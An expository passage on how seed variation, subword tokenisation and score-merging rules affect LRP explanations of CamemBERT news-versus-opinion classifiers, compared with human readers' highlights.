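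The comparison with the feature-based model offers another clue about the word boundaries. One of that model's features is the number of first-person pronouns, and its maps highlight the words that belong to each feature, so the program must separate "j'" from the verb to highlight it alone. Bogaert and Standaert put the scores from both models into lists of the same length, with one value per word, so they probably used the same boundaries for both. If the CamemBERT maps used larger units, some of the disagreement between the two models would come from how the text was divided rather than from what the models had learned.

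Capital letters add a small uncertainty. Bogaert and colleagues call their CamemBERT "case-insensitive", but the published tokeniser keeps capitals, as the piece ▁J shows. Unless they lowercased the articles first, the tokeniser may split "Aujourd'hui" at the start of a sentence differently from "aujourd'hui" in the middle, and a single average for the word would mix the two.

### One hundred models with the same tokeniser

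The main result of these studies concerns the role of chance in fine-tuning. A number called the seed determines the starting values of the classification layer, the order of the training articles and which neurons the program switches off at each step. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times on the same articles with different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 per cent. They then selected 100 models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and compared explanations only for texts that all 100 classified the same way.

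The explanations still differed widely. The team took the 100 most accurate models and, for two news texts of about 50 tokens each, paired the explanations from 50 models with those from the other 50. The average correlation was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other, where 1 would mean identical explanations and 0 unrelated ones. The models from the first three seeds all correctly classified an article on a parliamentary motion. The first two highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and the openings of clauses, while the third highlighted political actors, including "partis" (parties), "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne".

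Bogaert and Standaert turned this variation into one number. They generated explanations for 20 texts with 100 equally accurate models, each about 96 per cent accurate, compared with about 89 per cent for the feature-based model. For each text they calculated:

signal = variance, across words, of each word's average score over the models

noise = average, across words, of the variance of each word's score over the models

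In the texts presented, the signal-to-noise ratio reached only about 0.25, meaning that a word's score varied more between retrainings of the model than average scores varied between words. The feature-based model has no such noise because its training always ends at the same solution. Its signal was also higher, so its explanations distinguish more sharply between words, although it is the less accurate classifier.

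The correlations and the ratio are roughly consistent with each other. Suppose a word's score in each run is a fixed value for that word plus independent noise of the same size for every word. If r is the signal-to-noise ratio, then:

correlation between two runs ≈ r / (1 + r)

correlation between one run and the average of many others ≈ √(r / (1 + r))

A ratio of 0.25 gives 0.20 when comparing two runs, which is between the 0.15 and 0.42 that the team measured, and 0.45 when comparing one run with the average. The later papers compare each explanation with the mean of all the others, so 0.45 is the figure to expect there. The same explanations therefore look more than twice as stable by the later measure, and a reader comparing the two figures could mistake the change of formula for an improvement.

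The merging rule can affect the ratio too. In a hypothetical case where piece scores carry no information, every piece in every run gets an independent, non-negative random score, with the same average and a standard deviation equal to that average. Nine words in ten have one piece and the tenth has three. If the program takes the mean of each word's piece scores, all words have the same expected score and the signal is zero, apart from random variation left after averaging. If it takes the sum, the three-piece words score three times as high on average in every run, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.30, higher than the one Bogaert and Standaert found.

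If the team had summed the pieces, the tokeniser alone could in principle have produced a ratio of 0.25. Averaging them rules out this explanation, which is another reason to establish what the footnote means. But averaging also reduces noise in split words, so they may look more stable than whole ones.

### When explanations agree

Loncour and colleagues looked for conditions under which training randomness matters less. They began with ten-word English sentences whose class depended only on a first name, "John" or "James". They fine-tuned RoBERTa 200 times, kept 100 equivalent models and explained 80 texts. The models' explanations agreed almost perfectly with the mean explanation, and LRP gave a high score only to the name. Because only the name distinguished the classes, the experiment is also a check on LRP's faithfulness in a simple case.

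Shuffling the words of each sentence lowered agreement slightly. Replacing "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, had a larger effect, and agreement in that class fell to around 0.7. An explanation that scores only the words present cannot highlight a missing word. The models instead tended to give more weight to words at the beginning and end of the sentence and near the replacement.

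This experiment avoids split words by design. According to Loncour's thesis, "John" and "James" were suitable partly because each is a single token. Repeating the experiment with "Jimmie", which RoBERTa splits in two, would show whether a decisive word keeps its high and stable score when it is split into more than one token. A French version for CamemBERT could compare a name after a space with the same name after "d'" or "qu'".

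The largest difference was between two real tasks, sorting astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts and sorting French news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary of the abstracts separates the classes more clearly. Models reached 99.8 per cent accuracy on the abstracts and about 96 per cent on the articles, which fits that suggestion. But the tasks also differed in language, model, tokeniser and average text length (148 tokens for the abstracts and 339 for the articles), and any of these could contribute.

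### The words that CamemBERT highlighted

Averages over several models are steadier than single explanations, and Bogaert and colleagues used them to describe what CamemBERT had learned. They averaged the scores of each word that occurred at least ten times in the 1,000 test articles, and kept the words that ranked in the top hundred for at least five of ten models. The leading words for news include days of the week, reporting verbs such as "précise" (specifies) and "souligne" (underlines), and "selon" (according to). The leading words for opinion include "bref" (in short), "certes" (admittedly), "désastre" (disaster) and "pire" (worse), along with the exclamation mark and the semicolon.

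*Mieux comprendre pour mieux classer*, a UCLouvain poster by Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues, lists ten leading words per class for CamemBERT on the same kind of task. Nine of its ten news words also appear in the longer list. Of its opinion words, only "bref" and "idéologie" clearly do, though "humour", which the paper mentions in its discussion, may too. News writing seems to rely on a small set of formulas that every version of the model finds, while the cues in opinion writing seem more varied.

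In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) studied attention maps for 1,000 test articles through close reading and by ranking the highest-scoring tokens. They report that CamemBERT attends to reported speech and references to time in news, and to expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns in opinion. The explanations are plausible because linguists already associate these markers with the two genres. However, this does not establish that the model needed the markers, because the ranking does not involve removing them and running the classifier again.

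The table sets out how far each finding could depend on how words are formed. This analysis is based on the tokeniser and is not a result from the UCLouvain studies.

| Finding | What could change it |
|---|---|
| Days of the week in news | Very little, since these are common words that usually follow a space |
| Reported speech in news | Whether "a-t-il" is one unit or two |
| Expressive punctuation in opinion | Whether a mark typed directly after a word has its own score |
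| First-person pronouns in opinion | Whether "j'" and "m'" are separate from the verb |
| Evaluative adjectives in opinion | The merging rule, where the tokeniser splits the adjective |
| Familiar nouns in news | The merging rule, since rarer nouns have more pieces |

Averaging subword scores between spaces affects first-person pronouns most. Suppose that in "J'aime" the pronoun scores 0.30, the apostrophe 0.03 and the verb 0.09. The whole unit then scores 0.14. In "je déteste" (I hate), the pronoun has the same grammatical role but is a separate word, so it would keep its 0.30. In a ranking of words, "je" would therefore keep its full score, while the evidence from "j'" would be split across "j'aime", "j'ai", "j'espère" and many other units, most of them too rare to reach a minimum of ten occurrences. The finding that CamemBERT attends to first-person pronouns would probably still hold,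 because "je" is common on its own, but the measured effect would be too small.

If the program separates "j'" and averages its two pieces, the pronoun scores 0.165 in the same example. This is closer to the truth, but the apostrophe's low score still lowers the average. The program therefore still needs a merging rule after separating the pronoun from the verb.

Bogaert and colleagues noticed that the news list contains words people meet often, such as "ordinateur" and "aéroport", and based a new feature for the simple classifier on this observation. However, the tokeniser splits frequent words less often, so a mean over subwords would dilute their scores less. Familiar words could therefore rise in the list even if the model gave familiarity no special weight.

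Still, adding nine features drawn from the lists significantly raised the simple model's accuracy on *Le Soir*, from 76.8 to 80.6 per cent. The rise on RTBF articles, from 88.9 to 89.6 per cent, could have been due to chance. Besides familiarity, the new features covered time expressions, reporting verbs, passive verbs and discourse markers. Bogaert and colleagues added all nine together, so the gain does not show that familiarity helped.

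The rank of "aujourd'hui" has three possible explanations. The word is on the opinion list, perhaps because it ties the text to the writer's present. It also often opens a sentence, a position that tends to attract attention in BERT-style models. Finally, CamemBERT probably splits the word, so its rank may depend on the merging rule. Comparing its scores at the start and in the middle of sentences would separate the first two explanations, and printing the scores of its pieces would test the third.

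### Whether training matters more than tokenisation

These results can reasonably be read as showing that tokenisation matters less than retraining. Retraining alone changed how the words ranked in importance, even though the text, the tokeniser and the merging rule stayed the same. Nobody has measured an effect of that size for CamemBERT's tokeniser or for its merging rule. Someone with one fine-tuned model and one explanation should probably worry first about whether another seed would have given a different explanation.

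Averaging over many runs changes the comparison. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.25, the standard deviation of the noise is twice that of the signal. Averaging four runs makes them equal, and averaging 100 reduces the noise to a fifth of the signal. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of the merging rule, because CamemBERT splits "séquentielles" into the same four pieces in every run and the program combines them by the same formula. A list based on 100 models could be highly reproducible and still favour or penalise long words.

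Two models trained with different seeds may really rely on different words, in which case both explanations can be faithful. Variation between runs therefore gives some indication of how many ways there are to solve the task. Switching from a mean to a sum when merging subword scores does not change the model, so any new ranking comes only from how the analyst combined the scores, and the size of the change shows how much the explanation depends on that choice.

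If the piece scores or the models are still available, the UCLouvain material would allow a direct comparison without further training. An analyst could split the 100 models into two halves, average the word scores in each half, and measure how far the two rankings differ. The analyst could then use all 100 models to compare the ranking by mean piece score with the ranking by summed piece score. If the second difference were larger than the first, the merging rule would matter more than the remaining randomness, at least for averaged results. Repeating the test with "j'aime" as one word and then as two would compare the effect of word boundaries with that randomness.

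### What readers marked

Even when models agree on an explanation, people may not find it convincing. In the conference paper *Mapping Subjectivity in Press Discourse*, the same team (Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon, 2023) asked 36 journalism students to judge excerpts from 150 RTBF articles and highlight signs of subjectivity. At least ten students read each excerpt. Students and CamemBERT rated the same articles as objective or subjective, but they appeared to respond to different tokens.

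The later study by Bogaert and colleagues compares explanations from a group of readers with those from a group of 100 CamemBERT models that differed only in their seeds. First, 26 students, most in their early twenties, classified 60 excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens as news or opinion. They marked the passages behind each decision in yellow, orange or red, according to importance. All the students agreed on 16 excerpts, and the researchers selected ten of these for another 16 people to annotate.

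Choosing texts with unanimous labels makes the readers look more certain than they would be on ordinary articles. One of the five news excerpts shows how much this may matter. Six of the 40 people who explained their decision on it called it opinion. All six must have been among the 16 additional annotators, since the students had been unanimous. Journalism students may have learned to recognise the genre by cues that other readers do not use.

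People marked fewer but longer passages than the models did. They left most of the text blank and often gave a whole phrase the same colour. LRP gave at least some importance to many scattered tokens and high importance to few. When people marked something, they chose "very important" most often, then "important", then "slightly important", the reverse of the models' pattern.

The number of separate passages in a model's explanation depends partly on how the text is divided into units. Splitting "l'idée s'installe" (the idea is taking hold) at spaces gives two words and at most two colours, while also separating the elided words gives four words and up to four colours. Larger units would therefore make the model's passages somewhat fewer and longer. This could change the size of the contrast with readers, but is unlikely to remove it, because readers mark phrases of several written words.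 A comparison based on unmerged subword pieces would exaggerate the contrast.

Readers also chose different evidence from the models. In a news text about financial figures, readers marked the named source, the words for "figures" and "study", dates and numbers, while the models gave more importance to quotation marks and the verb "commente" (comments). In an opinion text, readers favoured loaded verbs such as "gausser" (mock) and "s'inquiéter" (worry), while the models gave more importance to connectives, including "toutefois" (however) and "car" (because), and to the first and last tokens of sentences. Either set of cues could be used to classify an article, so the disagreement does not by itself show that LRP was wrong.

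All 42 readers classified one opinion excerpt as opinion, but 57 of the 100 models classified it as news. Explanations from the models that predicted news highlighted "autorise" (authorises), the main verb of a quotation. Explanations from those that predicted opinion highlighted "raison", from a phrase meaning "to be right to", which readers also marked as the most important word. The opening quotation mark and "Aujourd'hui" (today) scored highly in both groups, which suggests that their position mattered more than any evidence they gave for either class.

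People agreed with each other more than the models did on the top-scoring word, but when every token was counted, the models often agreed as much as people or more, partly because they shared a long tail of low scores. In the four texts the paper plots in detail, agreement between models levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion, while readers agreed slightly more on opinion than on news.

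Merging subword scores should affect the top-ranked word most, since a modest change in one word's score can change which word ranks first. The overall correlation would change less because it includes many words that CamemBERT keeps whole. The models all share the same tokeniser, so it cannot have caused the disagreement between them. But the merging rule could determine whether two models that both rely on a split adjective appear to agree on that adjective or on an unsplit word beside it.

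Bogaert and colleagues also tried to make the model's maps look more like the readers'. They sorted the continuous scores into four levels, first at equal intervals and then so that each colour covered as many words as it did in the human annotations. Maps that showed only the highest level were sparser and closer to what people had drawn. Measured agreement on the top word also rose. However, Bogaert and colleagues warn that dividing scores into a few levels creates ties, which can raise a correlation without any deeper resemblance. Matching the amount of colour improves plausibility by design but adds no information about what the model used.

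### How word length and neighbours affect perceived importance

Readers can misinterpret even perfect importance scores when they are shown as colours. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers how important highlighted words seemed in English and German texts. Superficial properties such as word length influenced the answers, although the colours already showed how important each word was. The researchers reduced some of these distortions by correcting the colours for expected misreadings, and by showing the scores as bars.

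Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in a follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, that the colour of an adjacent word also affects how important a word seems. The effect depended on whether the neighbour was to the left or right, and on whether the two words formed a phrase. Neither study tested French or compared ways of merging pieces, so their relevance to CamemBERT is an inference.

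Fragments would probably be especially vulnerable. If a display colours "inf", "arc", "tu" and "s" separately, the reader sees four short, adjoining items of different lengths instead of one word. To judge the importance of "infarctus", the reader has to combine the four colours by eye, in effect applying an unstated merging rule that may differ from person to person.

Colouring the whole word evenly avoids that task but creates another problem. A rare word tends to be both long and split into several pieces. Summing the pieces' non-negative scores gives the word a stronger colour, and its length makes the coloured area larger. If readers also read length as importance, the two biases add up. Averaging the scores would counteract the length bias, but only by accident and by an amount that depends on the tokeniser.

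Elision removes the space between neighbouring words. In "l'école", a pale article touches a dark noun, and the two form the kind of phrase in which neighbouring colours may interact. If the program treats "l'école" as one word, the article takes the noun's colour, and readers may think that the model used the article. If the program treats it as two words, readers can see the contrast but may find it hard to judge. A bar above each unit would make the difference easier to read.

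The colour scale can magnify all of this. In his attention maps, Loncour rescales the scores so that the highest-scoring word in a text has the full colour and the lowest has none. In his example, averaging the scores of each word's pieces gives "I" 0.7, "am" 0.1 and "Jimmie." 0.4, so "I" appears at full strength and "Jimmie." at half. If the program summed the pieces instead, "Jimmie." would score 1.2 and appear at full strength, while "I" would fade to 55 per cent, although its own score had not changed. A French reader could see "je" fade in the same way because a long adjective later in the sentence had been split into one more piece.

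Phrases might be a better unit for readers than pieces or words, since people mark phrases when they explain their own decisions. An analyst could mask all of "a-t-il indiqué" (he said) and record the change in the prediction, without merging piece scores or choosing boundaries inside the phrase. The analyst would still need a stated rule for choosing phrases. A reader study could show the same CamemBERT decisions with pieces, words or phrases coloured, and ask people to predict what the classifier will do when a marked part is removed. This would test whether a display helps them understand the model, which asking how convincing it looks would not.
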